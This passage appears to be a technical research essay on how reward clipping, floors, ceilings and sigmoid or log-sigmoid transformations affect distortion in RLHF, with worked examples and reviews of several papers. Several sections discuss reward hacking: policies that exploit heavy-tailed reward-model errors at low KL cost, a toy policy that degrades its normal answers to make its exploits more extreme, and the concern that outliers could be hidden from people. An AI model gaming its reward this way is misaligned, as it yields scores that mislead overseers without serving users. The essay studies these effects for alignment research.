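Brodkey and colleagues keep one comparison per user and accept the factor of about β/2, but guarantee it separately for each of many overlapping groups. Their method can serve different responses to users in different groups. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response within the KL budget, the group's distortion can approach 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was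 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which still gave that group about 78% of the average utility that its best single policy would have given it.

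## Distortion of RLHF when the reward is clipped

Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with reward clipping and find that exponential distortion is not built into the method. It comes from a mismatch between the comparison distribution μ and the reference policy π_ref. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between the two distributions. In a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion is of order

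β·B,

up to logarithmic factors. When μ = π_ref, it is at most a constant times β.

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, so clipped RLHF is optimal up to a constant when the two distributions match. This answers the question Gölz and colleagues left open, at least for the clipped version. The formula β·B does not apply at B = 0, because it would give a distortion of zero and distortion can never be below 1.

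The bound is tight, since some populations do lose a factor of order βB. Nash learning's distortion does not depend on B and stays at about β/2 for every μ and π_ref. A mismatch therefore makes the guarantee for clipped RLHF worse than the one for Nash learning by a factor of order B.

Distortion depends on the strength of the KL constraint. With a KL budget of zero, every method returns π_ref and the distortion is 1. With no constraint, unclipped RLHF chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most of order β² whatever π_ref is. Oko and colleagues prove bounds for several regimes of KL strength, and the β·B bound applies to only one of them.

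### How large the mismatch can be

If B bounds the log density ratio in both directions, no response is more than e^B times as likely under one distribution as under the other. B = 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and B = 5 allows a factor of 148.

Some mismatch is normal because reward models usually train on comparisons from an earlier policy or a mixture of policies, as Tang and colleagues point out. Small differences between two models also add up over a long text. If their log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.05 per token over a 500-token response, the log ratio is 25. With β = 4.6, the plausible value from the previous section, βB is then 115, whereas the guarantee for Nash learning is 2.34. The result describes the worst case and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so 115 is not a prediction.

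In their lay summary, Oko and colleagues call the loss from a mismatch relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. How extreme a mismatch is depends on what counts as one response. Treating all paraphrases of an answer as a single response never increases B and usually lowers it, because two models can give similar probabilities to a kind of answer while disagreeing about its exact wording. Grouping paraphrases this way only makes sense if users don't care which one they get.

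A large B also allows a large loss but does not guarantee one. In the three-response example from the previous section, RLHF ranked the much worse response b above a because raters almost always saw the best response, c. If just one in 5,000 of the compared responses came from π_ref, a and b would be compared often enough for a to get the higher reward. B would be almost as large as before, since c would still be far more common under μ than under π_ref.

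### What a bound linear in B rules out

For the distortion in this regime to grow like e^β, B must grow at least like e^β/β, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we ignore constants too, a distortion of 500 at β = 10 needs a B of about 50, and a distortion of 2.4 million at β = 20 needs a B of about 120,000. With B at 120,000, some response must be about 10^52,000 times as likely under one distribution as under the other. A language model might give a probability as low as 10^(−52,000) to one particular book-length text, but it is unlikely to give one that low to a kind of answer that raters see regularly.

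Unclipped RLHF can lose far more with a much smaller mismatch. In their proof of exponential distortion, Gölz and colleagues use a minority share of about 10·e^(−β), and the majority values a at 1/β. With β = 20, b's learned reward is 0.35 higher than a's and 17.6 lower than c's. If the KL weight λ is 0.024 and π_ref gives c a probability of e^(−760), with the rest split evenly between a and b, RLHF puts nearly all its probability on b. The best policy at the same KL divergence has over a million times as much average utility, even though βB is only about 15,000.

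As β grows, the loss in this construction grows exponentially, while βB grows only like β³ because the log ratio needed for c grows roughly like β². A bound of order βB can therefore hold only if the clip or the choice of KL regime excludes such cases.

A floor alone is enough to remove the loss in this example. If the floor is above the rewards of both a and b, RLHF splits its probability evenly between them, and the ratio falls to about 2 with a KL budget of log 2.

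### A case where the floor helps

The same thing happens at β = 10 with the rewards from the previous section, which were 0 for c, −8.31 for b and −8.41 for a. Their average utilities were about 1, 0.0002 and 0.1, respectively. A floor of −8 raises the rewards of both a and b to −8, so the policy keeps their reference odds of 1:1. The table shows the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under RLHF, for a KL budget of log 2.

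| Reference probability of c | Ratio, no clipping | Ratio, floor of −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^(−50) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10^(−367) | about 480 | 2.0 |

The floor makes little difference in the first row because RLHF already split its probability almost evenly between a and b. In the last row, the floor removes a reward gap of 0.09 that favored the wrong response.

The floor has to be set at the right level. A floor of −8.35 would raise a but not b, narrowing the gap without closing it, and the ratio in the last row would still be about 40.

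The remaining factor of 2 comes from the even split in π_ref. If π_ref instead produced b 99 times as often as a, c were out of reach, and the KL budget allowed the policy to move entirely to a, the clipped policy would keep the 1:99 odds of a to b and the ratio would be about 83. In this example, clipping therefore protects users only to the extent that π_ref already serves them well.

Developers often clip or rescale rewards to limit reward hacking, according to *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). In the example, the floor has an unrelated benefit. It corrects an error that comes from disagreement between users and would remain even with unlimited data.

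### A case where the floor hurts

Now suppose that all users have the same utilities, again with β = 10. An expert's answer worth 0.9 has a reward of zero, but the model cannot produce it. The model can produce two poor responses, worth 0.05 and 0.005, with reference odds of 1:99. Their learned rewards are −8.5 and −8.95. The gap of 0.45 is correct, and raters prefer the better response 61% of the time.

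The same floor of −8 gives both responses a reward of −8. The regularised policy then stays at π_ref for every λ above zero, with an average utility of

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00545.

The best response is worth 0.05, 9.2 times as much, but the difference is only 0.045. The share of that difference caused by the floor depends on λ.

| KL weight λ | Probability of the better response, no clipping | Average utility, no clipping | Average utility, floor of −8 |
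|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0057 | 0.0055 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.026 | 0.0055 |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 0.049 | 0.0055 |

At λ = 1, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref even without clipping, so the floor causes almost no loss, but at λ = 0.05 it causes nearly all of the loss.

The ratio of 9.2 depends on fixing the KL budget in advance, as the definition of distortion requires. The budget here is log 100, or about 4.6, just enough to move all the probability to the better response.

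With such a fixed budget, no guarantee of order β can hold for every possible floor, even when μ = π_ref. If the worse response's utility is lowered to 0.0005 and the better one's reference probability to one in 10,000, with the budget raised to match, the reference policy's average utility falls to about 0.0005. The ratio then rises to 99, although β is still 10 and the two distributions are identical. Smaller values can make the ratio arbitrarily large, so a developer can't choose an arbitrary floor and still rely on the matched-case result.

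A different zero point would prevent this harm. If zero is the average reward under π_ref for each prompt, the two poor responses have rewards of about 0.45 and −0.005, and a floor of −0.5 leaves both unchanged. But this zero point would also prevent the benefit in the previous example. Because c is so rare under π_ref, a and b would have rewards of about −0.05 and 0.05, also above the floor, and RLHF would choose b again. Both the harm and the benefit depend on setting the floor relative to an answer much better than anything the model usually produces. Such a floor removes a correct reward gap in this example and an incorrect one in the previous example.

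How much distortion a return to π_ref causes in practice depends on how good π_ref is. Brodkey and colleagues report distortion for a uniform reference policy, which is what users would get if every response had the same reward. In their coffee study, its distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.12, better than the 1.28 for Nash learning. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. In that study, distortion was 1.74 for the uniform policy and 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because the uniform policy gave a third of its probability to two factually wrong answers. Neither study used reward clipping, but the second shows that equal rewards can lead to high distortion when the reference policy often gives answers that hardly anyone wants.

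### How the height of the floor limits the loss

When users agree, a floor on the reward corresponds to a utility h, and every response with utility below h gets the same reward. In the example with two poor responses, β = 10, so one point of reward corresponds to 0.1 of utility. The floor is 8 points below the reward of an answer with utility 0.9, so h is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

An earlier section bounded the loss from a floor by the average amount by which it raises the rewards of the responses that the clipped policy produces. That amount is at most βh for any one response. Dividing by β converts the bound to utility:

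loss ≤ h × π_c(F),

where π_c(F) is the probability that the clipped policy produces a response below the floor. The loss here is in average utility minus the KL penalty, which becomes (λ/β)·KL in these units. With h = 0.1, the floor can never cost more than 0.1, and it costs much less if the policy rarely produces poor responses.

A low floor guarantees a small difference, but it does not limit the ratio. With h still at 0.1, the best reachable response can have a utility of 0.05 while the clipped policy almost always produces one with utility near zero, so the ratio can be enormous.

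When users disagree, even the limit on the difference can fail, because a response with a low reward may have a high average utility. Suppose that β = 10 and that raters compare each response only with a reference answer whose reward is zero. Of the users, 32% value one response at 1 and the reference answer at 0, while the other 68% value the response at 0 and the reference answer at 0.24. The response wins just under 38% of comparisons, so its reward is slightly below −0.5. A floor of −0.5 would give it the same reward as the worst responses, although its average utility of 0.32 is about twice that of the reference answer.

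A response with a low enough win rate must have a lower average utility than the reference answer. For a given win rate, average utility is highest when some users value the response a full point more than the reference answer and everyone else mildly prefers the reference answer. For β = 10, even in that case, a response that wins less than about 26% of comparisons has a lower average utility than the reference answer. A 26% win rate corresponds to a reward of about −1.05. A reward floor below that level affects only responses that are worse on average than the reference answer, though it still removes the differences among the responses it clips.

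### Whether to measure poor responses by ratios or differences

For the two poor responses above, a ratio of 9.2 suggests a serious failure and a difference of 0.045 suggests a minor one. The literature uses both measures. Gölz et al. and Halpern et al. define distortion as a ratio, while *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) describes it as the worst-case difference in utility between the best winner and the one a voting rule chooses. That paper considers a direct definition for RLHF nontrivial and suggests keeping the underlying idea of choosing rewards that hold up in the worst case of whatever can't be learned from the comparisons.

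The best argument for ratios is that they show how much of the achievable utility a method delivers on a given prompt. On a hard prompt, even the model's best response may give users a utility of only 0.05. A method that delivers 0.0055 loses 89% of that, but the difference is so small in absolute terms that a limit on differences would let a developer neglect every such prompt. If the hard prompts come mostly from the same users, for example because they write in a language the model handles badly, those users bear most of the neglect. Ratios also stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by a constant, which is useful when the units are unknown.

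Someone who gives priority to badly served users also has a reason to care about proportional changes in utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both have the same average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of users' utilities. Under Nash welfare, raising one user's utility from 0.005 to 0.05 counts as much as raising another's from 0.1 to 1. Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it can miss a large loss to a few users.

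The argument for using differences in utility rather than ratios starts from averaging across prompts. Suppose one method gets a utility of 0.0055 on a hard prompt where 0.05 was possible, and the full 0.9 on an easy one. Another gets 0.05 on the hard prompt but only 0.8 on the easy one. The first method's ratio on the hard prompt is far worse than the second's on either prompt, but its average utility is higher, at 0.453 compared with 0.425. The best possible average is 0.475, so the first method's ratio after averaging is only 1.05. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, so a bad ratio on a hard prompt counts in full in their worst case.

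Ratios also depend on where zero utility lies. Adding 0.5 to both utilities here would cut the ratio from 9.2 to 1.09 but leave the difference at 0.045. Halpern and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite when a policy's average utility is zero, even if the best possible policy achieves only 0.001.

When users agree and β is known, comparisons determine utility differences exactly, because each difference is the reward gap divided by β, but they never determine utility ratios. When users disagree, comparisons do not determine even the differences in average utility.

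A worst-case bound on differences is still possible. Brodkey and colleagues prove one for any policy that no policy within the KL budget beats more than half the time, as in Nash learning. With unlimited comparisons, the loss in average utility is at most

(L/ℓ − 1)·R.

Here L/ℓ is the factor of about β/2 from the previous section, and R is how much higher average utility would be if each user received their favourite response instead of responses from the best single policy within the budget. The proof applies the linear bounds on σ to each user's shortfall from their favourite response instead of to their utilities. Adding a constant to all of a user's utilities leaves these shortfalls unchanged, so the bound doesn't depend on where zero is set on the utility scale.

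R is large when users prefer different responses or when the KL budget is too small for the policy to reach their favourites. For the two poor responses with a budget of log 100, R is zero because all users share a favourite that the policy can reach. The bound on the loss is then also zero, so a method that used the pairwise win rates would find the better response. The clipped policy loses 0.045 on the same comparisons, and disagreement between users cannot explain that loss.

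Differences are better than ratios for measuring how a floor affects average utility, because they match the quantity being averaged and do not depend on an arbitrary zero. Ratios become more informative when zero has a clear meaning, such as an answer that gives the user no help, and when the question is how well a method serves the users or prompts for which even the best available response is poor.

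## The case for clipping, and other ways to bound a reward

Real reward models make mistakes, although most of the examples so far have treated the learned reward as an exact summary of raters' choices. The case for clipping is that these mistakes are likely to be worst at extreme scores, and training pushes the model toward the highest scores.

### Why high scores deserve the least trust

Suppose a response's learned reward is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Responses with a learned reward of 4 then have an average true value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, error. A policy that moves towards high scores therefore selects for positive errors as well as true value.

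At high scores, the reward also exaggerates small differences in quality. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that beat a good reference answer in 99% and 99.9% of comparisons. The answers' learned rewards differ by 2.3, so with λ = 1 training multiplies the odds of the model giving the better answer over the other by 10. People would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

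Training can also move the policy away from the kinds of responses that raters compared. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, studied four language models and 15 datasets and found that responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in its internal representation, far from the responses the language model gave before RLHF. This supports the argument only indirectly, because it measures the distance between responses, not how high they score.

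### How heavy-tailed errors get past the KL penalty

If the errors in the reward are normally distributed, a high score still brings some real value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it may bring almost none if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0 as t grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

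If the learned reward has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, take all responses with a reward above t and raise their total probability to 10/t. They then contribute at least 10 to the average reward, however large t is. Let p(t) be their probability under π_ref. The KL cost is roughly

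(10/t) · log((10/t)/p(t)).

If p(t) shrinks exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty doesn't fall to zero. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty does fall to zero. The table compares the two cases.

| Reward threshold t | New probability | KL if p(t) = 1/t² | KL if p(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
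| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy's average utility differs from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). For the heavy tail in the last row, this bound is less than 0.01, so users gain almost nothing even though the average reward has risen by about 10 or more.

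The result is different if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering the KL weight then raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. They also note that the harmful policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may produce others.

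A KL budget may not prevent the problem either. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average reward is large, the policy does better by lowering the quality of its normal responses to make its exploits more extreme than by exploiting the reward model less often.

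### Why a ceiling blocks this

A ceiling on the reward limits how much a rare response can contribute. If the reference policy's average reward is zero and the ceiling is 10, a response with a probability of 0.001% can add at most 0.0001 to the average. To get a high average reward, the policy must produce high-scoring responses often, which increases its KL divergence from the reference policy and is easier for developers to notice.

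The ceiling must apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function such as σ to the average reward and then subtracts a KL penalty. A few enormous scores can push that average into the flat part of σ. The objective can then improve only by reducing the KL divergence, so near-optimal policies end up with about the same utility as the reference policy.

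*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, suggests a second remedy of capping how much the policy can raise the odds of any action relative to the reference policy. A reader objected in the comments that training would have to sample the extreme responses in order to learn them, and that such large rewards would be easy to spot. The reply accepted this as a fair criticism, but raised the remaining concern that future forms of training might optimise better or hide the outliers from people. In the last row of the table, π_ref produces the heavy-tailed responses only once in a trillion samples, which supports the objection.

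Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. It was unclear whether its scores for random token strings were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences reached a maximum of 2.24, compared with an average score of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and newer reward models may behave differently.

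For reward models like these two, the reason to use a ceiling is ordinary overestimates, not the theorem. But a ceiling can do harm if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, where bounding the reward could have unintended effects.

### A floor needs a different defence

The heavy-tail argument does not support a floor. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1,000 points. The policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing that response 1% of the time. If the reward model instead underrates such a response by 1,000 points, the policy can only stop producing it, which raises its average reward by at most 0.001.

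One possible defence of a floor is that low scores are noisy, because large reward gaps take thousands of comparisons to measure. But if raters directly compare two poor responses with rewards of −6 and −8, the better one wins 88% of the time. A developer could collect such comparisons instead of discarding the difference.

A floor might also protect good responses from mistaken penalties. Suppose the model has four possible replies to the student's email, all equally likely under the reference policy. Three have learned rewards of 2, 1 and −1, and the fourth is a good reply that the reward model wrongly scores at −30. With λ = 1, the optimal policy practically never produces the fourth. A floor of −3 raises its probability to only 0.5%. Training would still sample it occasionally, so a corrected reward model could raise its probability further, but few users would see it until then.

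The better reason for a floor is to keep extreme scores, such as the earlier garbled reply's −30, from distorting the gradient. This supports only a loose floor, one that affects just the outliers.

### Four transformations compared

Developers can limit high rewards without making low ones equal. What matters for poor responses is the slope of the transformation at low rewards, meaning how much the transformed reward changes when the learned reward changes by one point. With the reference answer's reward set to zero, four options are:

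- hard clipping to the range from −2 to 2;
- the sigmoid σ(r), which under the Bradley–Terry model is the probability of beating the reference answer;
- the log-sigmoid log σ(r), the logarithm of that probability;
- the Inada-inspired transformation, which is 2r for rewards below zero and log(r + 1) above.

| Transformation | r = −6 | r = −2 | r = 0 | r = 2 | Slope at r = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
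| Hard clipping | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Log-sigmoid | −6.00 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | 0.998 |
| Inada-inspired | −12 | −4 | 0 | 1.10 | 2 |

The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of zero but no lower bound, so it addresses the objection about heavy-tailed error without losing differences among poor responses. The Inada-inspired transformation has no upper bound, but its logarithm turns a tail like 1/t² into an exponential one, which is enough to rule out the low-KL policies described above.

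The slopes can mislead because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL weight. It is fairer to compare policies with the same KL divergence, adjusting λ for each one. The next table does this at a KL divergence of 1.74 for the earlier example, which has learned rewards of 1, −2 and −6 and reference probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Transformation | λ | Good | Poor | Worst |
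|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 86.6% | 12.9% | 0.5% |
| Hard clipping | 0.69 | 89.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Sigmoid | 0.16 | 89.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.62 | 85.9% | 14.0% | 0.06% |
| Inada-inspired | 1.60 | 86.2% | 13.6% | 0.2% |

The sigmoid policy behaves much like the hard-clipped one, producing the worst response about ten times as often as the policy trained on the unchanged reward. The log-sigmoid suppresses the worst response the most, even though the Inada-inspired transformation is steeper at low rewards. This is because the log-sigmoid compresses differences among better responses more, which leaves a larger share of the total range for the poor ones.

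A sigmoid can still be much better than a hard clip during training. A floor of −3 gave all four attempts at the hard proof a GRPO advantage of zero. With a sigmoid, their rewards are tiny but different, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences, giving advantages of 1.62, 0.03, −0.78 and −0.87. The attempts stay in the same order, although the two worst have nearly the same advantage. An algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation would learn very little from these rewards.

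### Experiments with bounded and reshaped rewards

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of success. They call a response good if raters would prefer it to a reference answer, which happens with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. They want the policy to be proportional to

π_ref(y) · P(y is good)^(1/λ).

Comparing this with the formula for the RLHF optimum shows that the training reward must be log σ(r − r_ref).

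The same derivation gives a way to combine rewards for different qualities. If raters judge each quality independently, adding the log-sigmoids gives the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in every respect. For example, one response might beat the reference answers 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but with the transformed rewards and λ = 1, training favours the more balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

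Wang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using PPO with a range of KL weights and reward models trained on human comparisons from Anthropic. For helpfulness, the reference value was the estimated 85th percentile of the model's rewards on the same prompt before RLHF. For harmlessness, it came from variations of "I can't answer that". They evaluated the results with a larger reward model not used in training and with a prompted language model. On both measures, the models trained on the log-sigmoid did better than those trained on the raw reward at every level of KL divergence.

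The transformed reward also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. At similar KL divergences, it produced fewer very high and very low scores. The drop in very low scores is the result most relevant to poor responses, although the scores came from the reward model used in training.

The reference value mattered. Subtracting it without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected for a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference value of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. If the reference value is too low, the transformation flattens out while responses still need improvement, and if it is too high, it has almost no effect.

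Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, such as the sigmoid they use. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tested two simpler rescalings from the Fu paper. The first maps the lowest and highest sampled rewards to the ends of a fixed range, so a single outlier can squeeze all the other rewards together. The second subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, without any bound. In one setting, the second gave an average reward of 2.65, below the 2.95 that the model achieved with no reward guidance.

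*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Inada-inspired transformation. In economics, the Inada conditions describe a person who finds the first units of a good enormously valuable and values each extra unit less than the one before. The paper applies this idea to rewards, so that improving a very bad response counts for more than improving an acceptable one.

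The experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, with only the harmlessness reward transformed. A larger Gemma model, identified in a later version of the paper (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2026), judged its answers against those of a model trained on the untransformed sum. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons.

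Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed parts of the transformation.

| Slope below zero | Above zero | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 75% | 52% |
| 1 | Logarithm | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | Unchanged | 65% | 60% |

With a slope of 1 below zero, the model became evasive and its helpfulness collapsed. However, variation between training runs could explain much of the apparent benefit of a steeper slope for poor responses. In some of the paper's runs, the settings only added a constant to the helpfulness reward, which cannot change the optimal policy. One of these runs had win rates of 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, the same as the main result. Another, with a different constant, had 47% and 57%.

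### When the true reward is not the best one to train on

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* argues that even a perfectly accurate reward may not be the best choice under a KL penalty. It treats alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader first chooses a reward between 0 and an upper limit R, and a follower, the KL-regularised model, responds with a policy. The leader aims to maximise the policy's average true reward.

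In the paper's example, the model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on these true values with λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's share to 23%, for an average value to the user of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the share to 69% and the average to 1.69.

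With only two answers, however, a developer could get the same policy by keeping the true values and lowering λ to one third. The exaggerated reward helps because it moves the policy further, to a KL divergence of 1.00 instead of 0.07.

With more answers, the best reward gives R to every response whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The right threshold for each prompt is the average true reward of the resulting policy, which a developer can estimate from samples of the reference model. This reward is more extreme than ordinary clipping because it erases nearly all distinctions on both sides of the threshold.

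The result depends on limiting the range of the reward instead of the KL divergence. The four replies to the student's email have true rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. With equal reference probabilities, λ = 1 and R = 4, the best threshold lies between the full draft and the one-line apology. The full draft then gets a probability of 94.8%, and each of the other three gets 1.7%. The average true reward is 1.86, compared with 1.59 for training on the true reward.

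But the KL divergence has also risen, from 0.61 to 1.12. Training on the true reward with λ = 0.39 gives the same divergence and a higher average reward of 1.93, and the resulting model almost never advises ignoring the email. For any fixed KL divergence, training on a different reward cannot give a higher average true reward, because the exact RLHF solution for the true reward maximises that average.

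The threshold is optimal when the constraint is instead a limit on the reward's range. A reward between 0 and R can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(R/λ), which resembles the cap on odds in the blog post on heavy-tailed error. If a developer fears that large changes in odds will expose errors in the reward model, it makes sense to limit the range and to use all of it. This argument does not show that poor responses are equally bad for users.

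The paper replaces the hard threshold with a sigmoid, partly because the threshold gives many different responses the same reward. It tests this on two methods that steer a model's word choice during generation, without retraining the model. A separate reward model serves as the user's true reward. The table shows the average reward for Qwen3-8B on prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts.

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
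|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Original reward with a ceiling | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the mean sampled reward | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Sigmoid centred on the estimated threshold | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The last method had the highest average in all the settings tested. On average, GPT-4 rated its answers better than or equal to those from the original reward in 67% of comparisons. The experiments used the same reward strength for every method, chosen because it worked best for the original reward. They did not match the methods by KL divergence, so part of the gain may come from steering the model further.

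### Tests of clipping itself

In *LongR*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a floor on the reward without changing its upper end. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages as it reasoned. The model earned rewards for the right format, a correct answer and useful quotations. To score the quotations, a second model measured how much the question and the document reduced its uncertainty about each quoted passage. The quotation reward can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and it falls below −1 when the question and document more than double the uncertainty.

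A floor of −1 raised the score on LongBench v2, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long documents, from 36.23 to 36.98. Scores rose by 0.56 to 1.04 points on all five subsets. But when Yu and colleagues evaluated the model trained without the floor using three random seeds, its overall score ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, so the gain of 0.75 could easily be noise.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to tell good reasoning from bad. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. They used the critic's log-odds as rewards for individual tokens and clipped these rewards to prevent unstable updates. They varied the whole clipping range, comparing six settings by training Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems.

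| Clipping range | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about two points either way, and accuracy shows no clear trend as the range widens. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that clipping is a secondary choice once other measures have stabilised training. The first row is striking because a floor of zero gives the same reward to every token that the critic considers more likely bad than good. But the algorithm averages token rewards over each response, so two poor responses can still get different averages if one has a larger share of bad tokens.

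Neither experiment tests whether a floor loses the differences that raters saw among poor responses, because neither reward came from human comparisons of whole responses and both benchmarks check only the final answer. A model that replaced terrible wrong answers with nearly correct ones would get the same score. A direct test would train one policy with a floor and one without, using a reward fitted to human comparisons and the same KL divergence, and then ask raters to compare each policy's worst responses.
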